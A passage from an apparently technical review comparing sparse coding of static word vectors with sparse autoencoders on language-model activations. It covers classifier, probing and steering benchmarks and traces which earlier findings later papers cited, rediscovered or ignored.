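The older word intrusion test would probably have distinguished a random model from a trained one. In a table of random static vectors, the top four words on any direction have nothing in common, so judges would pick out the intruder only about 20% of the time. Each word occurs once in the table, so a feature cannot seem coherent by being active on many copies of the same word. In a test that uses passages, it can, because judges can easily tell four passages with "left" highlighted from a fifth with some other word highlighted. Paulo and Belrose tested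 only trained models, so it is unknown whether their test would distinguish trained models from random ones. Requiring the four passages to highlight different words would stop repeated words from making a feature seem coherent, but it would also penalise features that correctly track one word, like the Pythia features for the apostrophe.

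## Testing whether a decomposition is useful

A feature that people can name may still be of little use. Most researchers who decomposed word vectors wanted better word representations, so they checked whether a classifier worked better with the sparse codes than with the original vectors. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders mostly want to explain what a language model computes. They test whether the model still works when reconstructions replace its activations, and whether changing a feature changes the output in the way its label would lead one to expect. In 2025 several groups ran the classifier test on large models, and sparse codes did much worse than they had ten years before.

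### Sparse word vectors as classifier inputs

Faruqui and colleagues used eight tasks. They used one, a list of 353 word pairs with human similarity ratings, to choose the dictionary size and the L1 weight, and reported results on the other seven. One of the seven, SimLex-999, is also a list of rated word pairs, scored by the correlation between the human ratings and the cosine similarities of the vectors. The other six are classification tasks: labeling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, sorting questions by the kind of answer they need, separating three pairs of related newsgroups (baseball and hockey, IBM and Mac, atheism and Christianity), and deciding how three-word noun phrases group, as in "(blood pressure) medicine".

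For each classification task they trained a logistic regression, which adds up its inputs with learned weights. The input was the average of the vectors of all the words in the text or, for noun phrases, the three word vectors side by side. The averages over the seven tasks, with correlations multiplied by 100, were:

| Word vectors | Numbers per vector | Original vectors | Sparse codes | Binary codes |
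|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 76.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| word2vec | 300 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| Global-context | 50 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 |

Sparse coding gained 4.2 points on average, and the binary codes, which record only which features are active, gained 4.8.

SimLex was the exception, where sparse coding lowered the word2vec score from 43.6 to 41.7 and the multilingual score from 28.7 to 28.1, but raised the other two by about 2 points. Every classification score rose, by about 5 points on average, but some gains were tiny. With GloVe, accuracy on baseball and hockey rose from 95.9% to 96.3%, or three more correctly classified documents out of 796. The largest gain, from 63.8% to 79.2% on question types with the multilingual vectors, was 77 more questions out of 500.

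Averaging may explain part of the gain. Suppose the dictionary has the directions east, north and north-east, as in the earlier example. One text contains two words with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another contains two words that both have the vector (0.5, 0.5). Both texts average to (0.5, 0.5), so a classifier given only the average vector can't tell them apart. Their average codes differ, because the first text has 0.5 on east and 0.5 on north, while the second has about 0.71 on north-east. An average of 3,000-number codes therefore keeps information about individual words that an average of 300-number vectors loses. SimLex compares single words and trains no weights, so the codes don't have this advantage there.

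Sparsity alone did not raise the average score. Faruqui and colleagues also tried two ways of simplifying the vectors without lengthening them, one of which replaced every positive number with 1 and every other number with 0. The simplified vectors averaged 69.0 and 69.8, compared with 71.0 for the original vectors and 75.2 for the sparse codes.

### Tagging words and choosing senses

Berend tested sparse codes on part-of-speech tagging in 12 languages and on finding names of people, places and organisations in three. He turned vectors of 64 numbers into codes with 1,024 entries and passed them to a conditional random field, a classifier that labels all the words of a sentence together. Its input for each word was the active features of that word and its two neighbours. A second version used the original 64 numbers in place of the active features.

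The sparse version was better with every kind of word vector he tried. Tagging accuracy rose by 3.3 points for the best vectors, from 91.2% to 94.4%, and by 10.4 points for GloVe. For names, the F1 score with the best vectors rose from 71.5 to 77.5. Tagging accuracy hardly depended on the L1 weight until more than 99.5% of the coefficients were zero.

Berend also compared the codes with features that experts had designed by hand, and varied the number of training sentences:

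| Training sentences per language | Sparse codes | Hand-built word features | Hand-built word and character features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 84.8% | 70.3% | 81.1% |
| 1,500 | 91.9% | 85.1% | 91.8% |
| All, about 12,500 on average | 94.4% | 90.8% | 95.8% |

With 150 labelled sentences, the sparse codes beat even the features that include prefixes, suffixes and capital letters, but with all the data they fall 1.3 points behind. The comparison leaves out the dense vectors, so it does not show that the gain on scarce labelled text comes from sparsity. Any word vector learned from Wikipedia, sparse or dense, carries information about words that never occur in the 150 sentences.

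Berend later used sparse codes of transformer activations to choose the right sense of a word in context. In tests in 17 languages, a cross-lingual version raised the average F-score from 62.0 to 68.5. That version also used a learned mapping between models of different languages, so the gain does not show how much the sparse codes contributed.

### Whether the model still works

Reconstruction error measures how much of a vector the code misses, but not whether the missing part matters to the model. Researchers therefore run the model on ordinary text, replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, and measure the loss, which is the average error of the model's next-token predictions. They often report the result as the share of loss recovered:

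loss recovered = (L₀ − L_rec) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the loss of the unchanged model, L_rec is the loss when reconstructions replace the activations, and L₀ is the loss when zeros replace them. If these are 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0, the autoencoder recovers 95% of the loss. That percentage is high mostly because zeros raise the loss so much. The rise from 3.0 to 3.4 is large for a language model.

Gao and colleagues instead expressed the drop in prediction quality as an equivalent reduction in training compute. When reconstructions from their 16-million-feature autoencoder replaced GPT-4's activations, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

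### Changing a feature

Loss recovered evaluates the dictionary as a whole. To test one feature, Templeton and colleagues "clamp" it, which means fixing its coefficient at a chosen value while the model runs. Everything else stays the same, including the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, setting feature i to the value α changes the activation x to

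x + (α − fᵢ(x))·dᵢ

If the feature was inactive, this simply adds α times its direction.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* clamped features of Claude 3 Sonnet to several times the largest value they reach on ordinary text. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The "errors in code" feature gave more detailed results:

- At three times its maximum, on correct code, the model predicted an error message.
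- At minus five times its maximum, on code with a misspelt variable, the model predicted the output that the correct code would have produced.
- In the same setting, with one more Python input prompt at the end of the text, the model rewrote the function without the bug, though this depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

Another feature is active on functions that add numbers. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it on a function that multiplies its two inputs, the model gave 3 as the result for 1 and 2 and described the function as returning their sum.

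The researchers labelled these features using text on which the features are active, then tested them on text where most are inactive. A label that predicts the effect in a new setting is much stronger evidence than a high label score. But the researchers picked the examples, and they set features to five or ten times their maximum values, far outside the model's normal range. The examples also don't compare the features with directions found by a simpler method. Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features capture the model's computations.

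Researchers cannot test a decomposition of a static table of word vectors by changing a code and observing the table's behaviour, because the table computes nothing. They could raise the "clothing" coefficient of "tie" and find that its nearest neighbours are now shirts and jackets, but this follows from adding the direction and is not evidence about any behaviour. If a classifier uses the table, changing a code tests what that classifier learned. Researchers can edit a vector and see what the network does only when the table is part of a larger network, as GPT-2's input table is.

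### The metrics in SAEBench

SAEBench, the benchmark on which DB-KSVD scored about as well as autoencoders of the same size, combines tests of all these kinds. It includes loss recovered, automated interpretation, absorption and RAVEL, the test of editing a single fact about an entity. It also has four others:

- Sparse probing tests how well one or a few features classify texts, for example by topic or language.
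- Spurious correlation removal takes a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, such as gender when it predicts a profession, and tests whether removing a few features corrects it.
- Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing the features for one category harms the classifier for that category and no other.
- Unlearning tests whether suppressing some features makes the model forget hazardous biology while it keeps its other knowledge.

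Most of these metrics rank autoencoders against each other, so a dictionary can score best on all of them and still do worse than a method that uses no dictionary.

### Probes on 113 datasets

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued that if autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, their features should make better probe inputs than raw activations, especially when the training data are poor. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball, and used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text.

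To build each probe on sparse codes, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those features. They compared these probes with five kinds trained on the activation itself: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

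Someone who tries many probes and reports the best test score will overstate performance, because some probes score well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a method they call a quiver of arrows. For each task, they chose the best of the five ordinary methods on validation data and recorded its test score. They then repeated the process with the sparse probes included. The difference between the two test scores measures the gain from having sparse autoencoders available.

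With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the researchers chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks based on validation data, and the average test score fell slightly. Sparse probes also didn't help with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data. Validation data are misleading when up to half the training labels are flipped or the kind of text changes between training and testing, so in those cases the researchers compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression. The sparse probe did worse on average in both. The main results also held for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

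The best single feature for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was 0.64 on texts translated into French, because it is active on the English phrase and not on the French one. Not every feature has this limitation, since the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active in several languages. But a reader could not tell from a label like "mentions of living rooms" that the feature misses the French phrase.

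In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that sparse probes did slightly better than ordinary ones. Their method took each feature's largest value across all tokens of the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same on 60 tasks, and the share of tasks on which the sparse probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the competing probes use every token too, by learning which tokens to weight most, and the share fell to 8.7%.

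Sparse features did perform better in one case, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in which the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single feature that is active on ungrammatical text matched the models' judgement far better than logistic regression did. A probe with thousands of weights can learn errors in its training labels much more easily than a probe that uses a single feature. The models' votes are uncertain, though, since human speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check. Logistic regression could also have revealed the labelling problem, because most of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels were in fact ungrammatical.

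### Steering on 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a large comparison that tests the other main use of features, changing a model's behaviour. It used 500 concepts at each of four places across two Gemma models. The concepts came from the published labels of autoencoder features at those places, so each concept had a feature that supposedly represented it.

The simplest alternative *AxBench* tested was a difference in means. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that express it, and the researchers collected 72 ordinary responses from the model under test. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations is nearly the same operation as clamping a feature. *AxBench* also tested fine-tuning, plain prompting and several other methods.

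For steering, each method had to make the model express the concept while it answered an ordinary instruction. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and a single 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore scores 0 if it makes the model praise the bridge in every answer and ignore the instructions. Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in text, including texts that use a related word in a different sense.

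Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning, and difference in means was among the best at detection. The autoencoder features were not competitive at either task, and difference in means beat them at both. Prompting has an advantage here because the models had been trained to follow instructions, but that doesn't explain why the features did worse than a difference-in-means direction computed from 144 examples.

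Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results in the same year. It tested whether sparse features help detect harmful requests and found that ordinary linear probes did better, especially on kinds of request absent from the training data. The team then cut back its work on sparse autoencoders and did more on probes. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga identifies this change as the moment when opinion in the field turned.

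### Replies and follow-ups

In that essay, agarriga calls the turn an overcorrection, while admitting that sparse autoencoders had not helped the author's own research. One argument is that researchers who trace a computation through features can account for incomplete reconstructions by including the reconstruction error as an extra term. If the error term matters, the features have missed something, and if it doesn't, they are good enough for that computation. Anthropic has traced many computations this way.

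The essay's larger claim is that sparse autoencoders are the best available attempt to find the concepts a model uses. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only look for a concept that someone has already thought of. Probing and steering benchmarks also supply the concept in advance, so they don't test unsupervised methods where those methods have the most to offer. Kantamneni and colleagues partly agree. They found flaws in datasets by reading the top features. For example, a feature that seemed to detect AI-written text mainly responded to full stops, because the AI-written texts in the data ended with one more often. But they found the same flaw by running a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. Sparse autoencoders still have an advantage, because a dictionary can separate several causes while a probe gives one direction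 per task, but the advantage is smaller than it first seemed.

Kantamneni and colleagues list three other positive results from 2024, in which sparse features helped remove bias from a classifier, find flaws in a model of human preferences, and stop a model from writing regular expressions when labelled data were scarce. Each result covers a single case, and the rival methods used for comparison vary in strength.

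Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* steered with badly labelled features. They label features with human data from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they checked how well the share of a post's tokens on which the feature is active predicts the tag. They dropped rare tags, along with features that scored low on a test that predicts steering ability, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They also chose each feature's steering strength separately from 20 values.

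Steering with these features scored close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains few parameters, on the *AxBench* scale, but still below prompting. Features from less sparse autoencoders also steered well. These results weaken the claim that sparse features cannot steer, and support the suspicion that automatic labels were partly responsible for poor steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result does not overturn the benchmark result. They choose concepts that have a good feature, whereas a user starts with a concept and needs a feature for it. Their labelling also needs thousands of tagged posts, and anyone with such data can compute a difference in means instead.

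### Whether the two records conflict

Faruqui and colleagues (2015) found that sparse codes beat dense vectors as classifier inputs, but Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that they don't. Both results can be right, because the setup of the 2015 comparison favoured sparse codes and the setup of the 2025 comparison favoured dense vectors.

The length of the input probably matters most. A linear classifier with n inputs and an offset can fit any labelling of almost any n + 1 examples. A probe on the 3,584 numbers of a Gemma-2-9B activation can therefore fit its 1,024 training examples whatever their labels are, so extra inputs can't improve that fit and could only help the probe generalise. The question classifier of 2015 had 5,452 training examples and at most 300 inputs, so increasing the inputs to 3,000 could help it much more. In the older results, sparse coding gained 5.3 and 6.7 points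 with the word vectors of about 50 numbers, but only 1.4 and 3.2 points with those of 300, which fits this explanation. The word vectors also differ in training text and quality, so these four cases are weak evidence.

The codes also keep different amounts of information. The GloVe codes used about 270 active features to represent 300 numbers, while one of the autoencoders that Kantamneni and colleagues used had about 114 to represent 3,584 numbers. Their probes did better with less sparse autoencoders and with more features per probe, as expected if the codes were losing information the task needs. The probes also used at most 128 features, whereas Faruqui and colleagues gave the classifier the whole code.

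Combining several tokens helped the sparse codes in both studies. In 2015, the classifier received an average over the words. In 2025, sparse probes beat dense probes far more often when they used the whole text, until the dense probes also had a good way to use it. Faruqui and colleagues did not try a stronger classifier on the dense vectors, so part of their gain might have disappeared in the same way. The encoder is less likely to explain the difference, since K-SVD and trained encoders score about the same on sparse probing with small dictionaries.

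A like-for-like comparison would test static vectors and activations on the same labelled tasks, with the same choice of classifiers. Dense vectors and codes would each use the best available way of combining tokens. The number of training examples would range from well below the length of the vector to well above it, and the codes would range from very sparse to nearly dense. A solver and an encoder would both compute codes from the same dictionary. A control would replace the dictionary with the same number of random directions and use the same non-linear function. If random directions helped a classifier as much as learned ones, the gain would come from having more inputs, not from the learned features.

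## Earlier findings that were cited, rediscovered or ignored

Faruqui and colleagues compared sparse codes with dense vectors on labelled tasks in 2015. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues made a broad comparison of the same kind on a large language model in 2025. Researchers in the years between may not have known about the earlier work, or may have decided that it did not apply to transformers. Dates and citations can rule out some explanations for such gaps.

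An earlier finding counts as cited if a later paper names the earlier work and credits it with that finding. It counts as rediscovered if later researchers report the same result without naming the earlier work, or learn of that work only after their own experiments. It counts as ignored if later researchers neither build on it nor test it.

A missing citation does not prove that researchers were unaware of earlier work. Adly Templeton used existing word vectors as a ready-made dictionary in *Word Equations* (2020), and later became second author of the paper by Bricken and colleagues and first author of the Claude 3 Sonnet study. Both later studies instead learned their dictionaries from activations and labelled the features afterwards. Templeton knew the 2020 method, so not using it was a choice. Word vectors are also a poor starting dictionary for a large model, because no single word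 describes features such as "errors in code".

### Who names whom

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper on small artificial networks, prompted the search for features in superposition. The idea was older, and Templeton and colleagues trace it to Arora and colleagues' work on word senses and to Gabriel Goh's 2016 essay *Decoding the Thought Vector*, which applied sparse coding to the internal vectors of image networks.

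The main papers of 2022 to 2024 name the following earlier work on language:

| Later work | Earlier language work it names | Named for |
|---|---|---|
| *Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022 | Arora and colleagues | the idea of superposition |
| Conjecture, 2022 | none in its introduction | |
| Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Yun and colleagues | a similar approach |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian, Zhang, Panigrahi and Yun, each with colleagues | earlier uses of dictionary learning |
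| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Arora and colleagues; Yun and colleagues | superposition; dictionary learning on a transformer |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Yun and colleagues | an earlier application to a language model |

The name not yet met is Panigrahi, whose *Word2Sense* (2019) built sparse word vectors with coordinates meant to correspond to senses.

The introduction to the Conjecture report instead draws on neuroscience and signal processing, citing Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper and two papers on sparse recovery from 2001 and 2003. It also mentions a 2022 study of "disentangled" representations by Whittington and colleagues, which had independently shown that autoencoders can recover true features under constraints that include sparsity and non-negativity.

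Hoagy Cunningham said in a forum reply that a literature search had found little beyond the BERT study. That is fair if the search was for sparse coding of transformer activations. But the BERT study could have led him to the earlier word vector papers, since Yun and colleagues cite Faruqui, Arora and Zhang in its introduction as examples of how dictionary learning can explain, improve and visualise static word vectors.

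The BERT study also had readers outside the large laboratories. *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, an undated essay by credwood, calls it the most promising work in the field at a time when Anthropic had published results only on toy models. Credwood adapted the study's code to GPT-style models but lacked the computing power to train a dictionary for them.

### How many features the BERT dictionary had

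Yun and colleagues write that a dictionary is typically overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than the vectors have dimensions. Bricken and colleagues call Yun and colleagues' BERT dictionary undercomplete, and Templeton and colleagues call it "non-overcomplete". BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so the disagreement is over whether the dictionary had more than 768 directions.

The paper gives the length of BERT's activations but not the size of its dictionary. Its sentence about the typical case may describe the general method and not the experiment. The appendix closely follows the one in the earlier word vector paper by Zhang and colleagues, which also has Yubei Chen and Bruno Olshausen as authors. That earlier appendix states a dictionary size of 1,000 for vectors of 300 numbers.

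Yun and colleagues also built a website where readers could explore more than the paper's selected examples. The site accepts feature numbers from 0 to 531, which implies 532 features, or 0.69 per dimension. This agrees with both Anthropic descriptions. The highest feature number in the paper's main text is 322.

The site may not show the whole dictionary. Several of the published features concern a single word, such as "mind", "park" or "left", and a dictionary of 532 features could cover only a tiny share of BERT's vocabulary this way. These features may also be weakly active on many other words that the lists of strongest examples do not show.

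The training times also weakly suggest a larger dictionary. Zhang and colleagues needed two to three hours on an Nvidia 1080 Ti. The BERT run used the same card and number of batches, but its batches were twice as large, its solver took twice as many steps, and its vectors were 2.56 times as long. If the time grew in proportion to the number of multiplications, 532 features would have taken about 14 hours. The run took two days, which would correspond to roughly 1,900 features, although running BERT and moving data may account for the difference.

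The best available estimate of the dictionary's size is therefore 532 directions, but this is not certain. If it is right, the dictionary has fewer directions than the activations have dimensions. As long as those directions are linearly independent, a vector that is an exact sum of features has only one exact code, and a single matrix can compute it. The proof by O'Neill and colleagues that a one-layer encoder must fail would not apply, because it assumes more features than dimensions. The dictionary would also leave at least 236 dimensions uncovered, so it would miss part of any activation that extends into them.

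The evidence about the two uses of "left" does not depend on the dictionary's size, but a dictionary with fewer features than dimensions cannot show that BERT represents more features than it has dimensions. In the paper's title, "superposition" means a weighted sum, as it does for Arora and colleagues.

### The autoencoder on word vectors

Conjecture trained its autoencoders five years after Subramanian and colleagues trained SPINE on word vectors. In its report, Conjecture credits sparse coding in general and describes the one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty as an extremely simple method. The researchers and a couple of others they had talked to had not expected it to recover the true features.

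Conjecture rediscovered the technique of Subramanian and colleagues, but not their result. Subramanian and colleagues had no list of true features for GloVe, so they relied on people to judge whether the learned features made sense. Conjecture generated its own data, so it could compare the learned directions with the true ones. Conjecture's score takes each true direction, finds the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity, and averages these maxima. If there are two true directions and their best matches have similarities of 0.95 and 0.85, the score is 0.9.

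Some earlier theory had suggested this result. The Conjecture report cites the study by Whittington and colleagues and a proof, in a textbook by Wright and Ma, that L1 minimisation can recover sparse combinations. The proof assumes the features are known, but an autoencoder must also learn them, so the experiment was still worth running.

A year later, Bricken and colleagues cited Subramanian and colleagues as earlier work but described their own autoencoder as similar to Conjecture's. They also noted that other groups had investigated the approach independently in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*. Bricken's group and Conjecture had some contact, since Conjecture thanked Trenton Bricken for comments in its report.

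Later researchers made less use of Subramanian et al.'s objection to L1 and their penalty on features with high average activity. Such a penalty would discourage features like the one Ait Hou and Hwa found in a GPT-2 dictionary, which was active on nearly half of all inputs. Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. both used an L1 penalty alone. The first language model studies also did not use learned ISTA, the encoder with several solver-like steps. Researchers returned to it when they began to measure the amortization gap.

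### Trees of features and nested dictionaries

Yogatama, Faruqui and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Word Representations with Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, wanted codes in which general features come before specific ones. They arranged the features in trees before training and replaced the L1 penalty with

Ω(a) = Σᵢ ‖(aᵢ, all coefficients below i in the tree)‖

Each term of the penalty is the length of a vector containing one feature's coefficient and those of all its descendants. Like L1, this penalty can push values to exactly zero, but it can remove a whole branch at once. A specific feature appears in its own term and in the terms of all its ancestors, so activating it increases all of those terms. Once it is active, activating the general feature above it adds little to the penalty.

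This bears on absorption. In the earlier example, an input contains two perpendicular directions, "begins with a" and "begins with as", both at strength 1, and L1 favours tilting the second towards the first until the general feature is inactive. Suppose "begins with as" is the child of "begins with a" in a tree. The penalties for three exact reconstructions are then:

| Specific direction | Coefficients (general, specific) | L1 penalty | Tree penalty |
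|---|---|---|---|
| Not tilted | (1, 1) | 2.00 | 1.41 + 1.00 = 2.41 |
| Partly tilted | (0.68, 1.05) | 1.73 | 1.25 + 1.05 = 2.30 |
| Tilted halfway between the two | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 | 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83 |

L1 is lowest when the general feature is inactive, whereas the tree penalty is highest in that case. The tree penalty is lowest when the general feature remains active and the specific direction has tilted a little. So in this example the 2014 penalty prevents the general feature from disappearing, but it does not remove the problem.

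Matryoshka sparse autoencoders approach the same problem differently. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues train several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest consists of the first few features, and each larger one adds more. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the dictionaries, so the first features are trained to reconstruct the activation as well as they can without the later ones.

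If the smallest dictionary contains "begins with a" but not "begins with as", its squared error on the example input is 1 when the general feature is active at strength 1, and 2 when it is inactive. Absorption therefore increases the smallest dictionary's error, even if it lets the largest dictionary use one fewer active feature.

The two methods have the same aim but work differently. In the 2014 method, every specific feature has an assigned parent, and the researchers must choose the shape of the trees in advance. A Matryoshka autoencoder only puts features in order, and a later feature may refine several earlier ones. Its design and name come from Matryoshka representation learning, a 2022 method for training vectors whose first few numbers work as a shorter vector, so Matryoshka autoencoders are a parallel development rather than a repeat of a known result. The tree penalty itself was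 ignored, though it was easy to find, since the four researchers who proposed it also co-wrote the 2015 paper on sparse word vectors that Bricken and colleagues cite.

### Binary codes and codebook features

Faruqui and colleagues' binary codes, which record only which features are active, did slightly better on average than their real-valued codes, so the strength of each feature evidently made little difference to those classifiers' performance.

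Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, applied a similar idea inside a transformer. They placed a table of learned vectors, a codebook, at chosen points in the network. At each of these points the modified network does three things:

1. It compares the activation with every vector in the codebook by cosine similarity.
2. It keeps the k most similar vectors and adds them up.
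3. It passes the sum to the next part of the network in place of the activation.

The researchers then trained the network further to work with these replacements. Each codebook vector is either in the sum or not, so the code is binary.

Binary codes lose information when a feature's strength matters. In the example with two overlapping directions, d₂ points the same way at half strength as at full strength, so the codebook method gives both the same code. A network can adapt to this during the extra training, for instance by using separate vectors for weak and strong versions of a feature. Faruqui and colleagues could not change the word vectors to suit the codes, so the classifiers they trained afterwards could use only the information the codes kept.

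Templeton and colleagues mention a binary-feature variant when discussing earlier work, and Alex Tamkin is a co-author of both Anthropic studies. The 2015 result from Faruqui and colleagues had less influence. Bricken and colleagues cite the paper for its use of dictionary learning, which is not the same as crediting or testing its finding about binary codes. In 2026, Vafaii and colleagues returned to features that are either on or off, but for a different reason. Their method computes the probability that each feature is present, whereas Faruqui and colleagues rounded codes they had already computed.

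### One dictionary for several layers

Yun and colleagues learned one dictionary from the pooled activations of all BERT's layers, though according to credwood they used every other layer in practice. The closest later counterpart is *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), which trained autoencoders on pooled layers. Anthropic's crosscoders, from *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), seem similar but share something else across layers.

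Write x⁽ˡ⁾ for the activation of one token at layer l. The BERT method approximates it as

x⁽ˡ⁾ ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ dᵢ

and a crosscoder as

x⁽ˡ⁾ ≈ b⁽ˡ⁾ + Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

In the BERT method, a feature has the same direction at every layer but a separate coefficient at each one. A crosscoder instead gives each feature a separate direction at each layer and a single shared coefficient, which the encoder computes from all the layers together.

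Suppose the feature for the verb "left" has strength 0 at layer 0, 3 at layer 2 and 5 at layer 4, always in the same direction. The BERT method gives three coefficients, 0, 3 and 5. A crosscoder can give one coefficient of 1 and store directions of length 0, 3 and 5. On a token where that coefficient is 0.5, the strengths must be 0, 1.5 and 2.5. In a sentence where the feature appears only at layer 4, the strengths might be 0, 0 and 5. The BERT method can represent this, but the same crosscoder feature cannot.

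The advantage reverses if the network rotates a feature between layers. The BERT dictionary then needs a second feature because one shared direction no longer fits, whereas a crosscoder stores a new direction for the same feature. A feature that persists through 12 layers also has one active coefficient in a crosscoder but 12 in the BERT method. The crosscoder is therefore better for listing features without duplicates, and the BERT method is better for showing at which layer a meaning emerges for a particular word.

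The researchers who introduced crosscoders knew of the BERT paper, because all of them had co-written the 2024 study that discusses it. They also proposed a different decomposition, so crosscoders are not a rediscovery. They could draw on the BERT paper's smooth curves of feature strength against depth as an earlier finding about how features persist in the residual stream.

### Weighting by frequency

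The word vector study by Zhang and colleagues and the BERT study by Yun and colleagues use almost the same pair of formulas. The main difference is that the BERT version weights by token frequency, and its formula applies that weighting only to the codes.

credwood, who worked with the code, describes the weights as applying to the whole error, as the stated aim requires. The formula is therefore probably a slip in the paper, and the experiment did what the researchers intended.

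Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues did not adopt this weighting and relied on more data and larger dictionaries to capture rare features. BeFOND, the iterative method Vafaii and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses a related correction. It compensates for rare features, whereas the BERT method compensated for rare tokens, and the two can differ a great deal. A feature for the start of a biography is rare, but it may be active on common words such as "born" and "was", in which case token weights would lower its influence further. Bruno Olshausen co-authored both the BERT and BeFOND papers, so the later correction was not an independent rediscovery.

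### What was new in 2022 and 2023

*Toy Models of Superposition* gave a new reason to expect overcomplete codes. Arora and colleagues had used a model of how text is produced to explain why an ambiguous word's vector is a sum of sense vectors. The Anthropic paper showed that training can lead a small network to represent more features than it has dimensions when those features are rarely active. Decomposing an activation then became a way to recover the features a network had packed together, as well as a way to get more readable vectors.

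The Conjecture report dealt with a practical problem that follows from this aim. Faruqui and colleagues could choose the sparsity weight and dictionary size by performance on a test task. Someone looking for a network's true features has no such score. On artificial data, the recovery of true features was good over almost a tenfold range of L1 weights, and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than the true one. The researchers then looked for signs of a good setting that do not require knowing the true features:

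- Features that are never active begin to appear when the L1 weight or the dictionary is too large.
- As the L1 weight rises, the reconstruction error stays nearly constant over a range and then jumps. This range includes the good settings, though it says less about the best dictionary size.
- Dictionaries of different sizes should agree if they have found the true features, because there are many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right.

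The results on a small language model differed from those on the artificial data, and the third sign, agreement between dictionaries, has proved hard to meet. In later tests, dictionaries trained on the same activations agreed only partly. If a real model has no single correct dictionary at a given size, comparing dictionaries cannot find one.

Bricken and colleagues also reported a negative result that helps explain why researchers decompose networks after training. They had hoped to train a transformer without superposition by forcing its neurons to be sparse. But even when only one neuron could be active at a time, single neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

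They explain this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The input contains one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each determines a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly. Otherwise it has to spread its prediction over three tokens, at a loss of ln 3. Its average loss is

¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always narrows the choice to two tokens, at a loss of

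ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training for next-token prediction favours the neuron with two meanings because it gives better predictions, even though the network has no overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder minimises squared reconstruction error instead, which may not create the same incentive. This is a reason to use the older two-stage approach of training the vectors first and decomposing them later.

The most important change was in the criteria for a good decomposition. Bricken and colleagues required that people can describe when a feature is active, that they can describe its effect on later layers in a way that fits the first description, and that the features together account for much of what the layer does. Research on static vectors had tests for only the first criterion, because a table of vectors has no later layers. Yun and colleagues had a full network, but they changed only its input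 text, not its activations. The three criteria, together with labels written by language models and encoders trained on billions of activations, separate the 2023 studies from the earlier ones more clearly than the decomposition does.

### The criticism of repeated work

Some researchers have accused mechanistic interpretability researchers of repeating and renaming older ideas. Stephen Casper made this argument in early 2023, before that autumn's sparse autoencoder papers, in a series of posts called *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. As one example, he compared the work on polysemanticity and superposition with research on entangled and disentangled representations. Researchers in that field had long studied how to make each unit of a network represent one factor in the data.

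Bricken and colleagues acknowledge disentanglement research as related work. They explain that their problem differs from its attempts to find sparse representations because their dictionary is overcomplete, so they have to recover a long code from a shorter vector.

This is a good reply to the comparison with disentanglement, but it does not distinguish the new work from sparse coding of word vectors, because Faruqui et al. and Subramanian et al. had already learned overcomplete dictionaries. The reply there is that Anthropic's paper cites this earlier work and does not claim the decomposition as its own.

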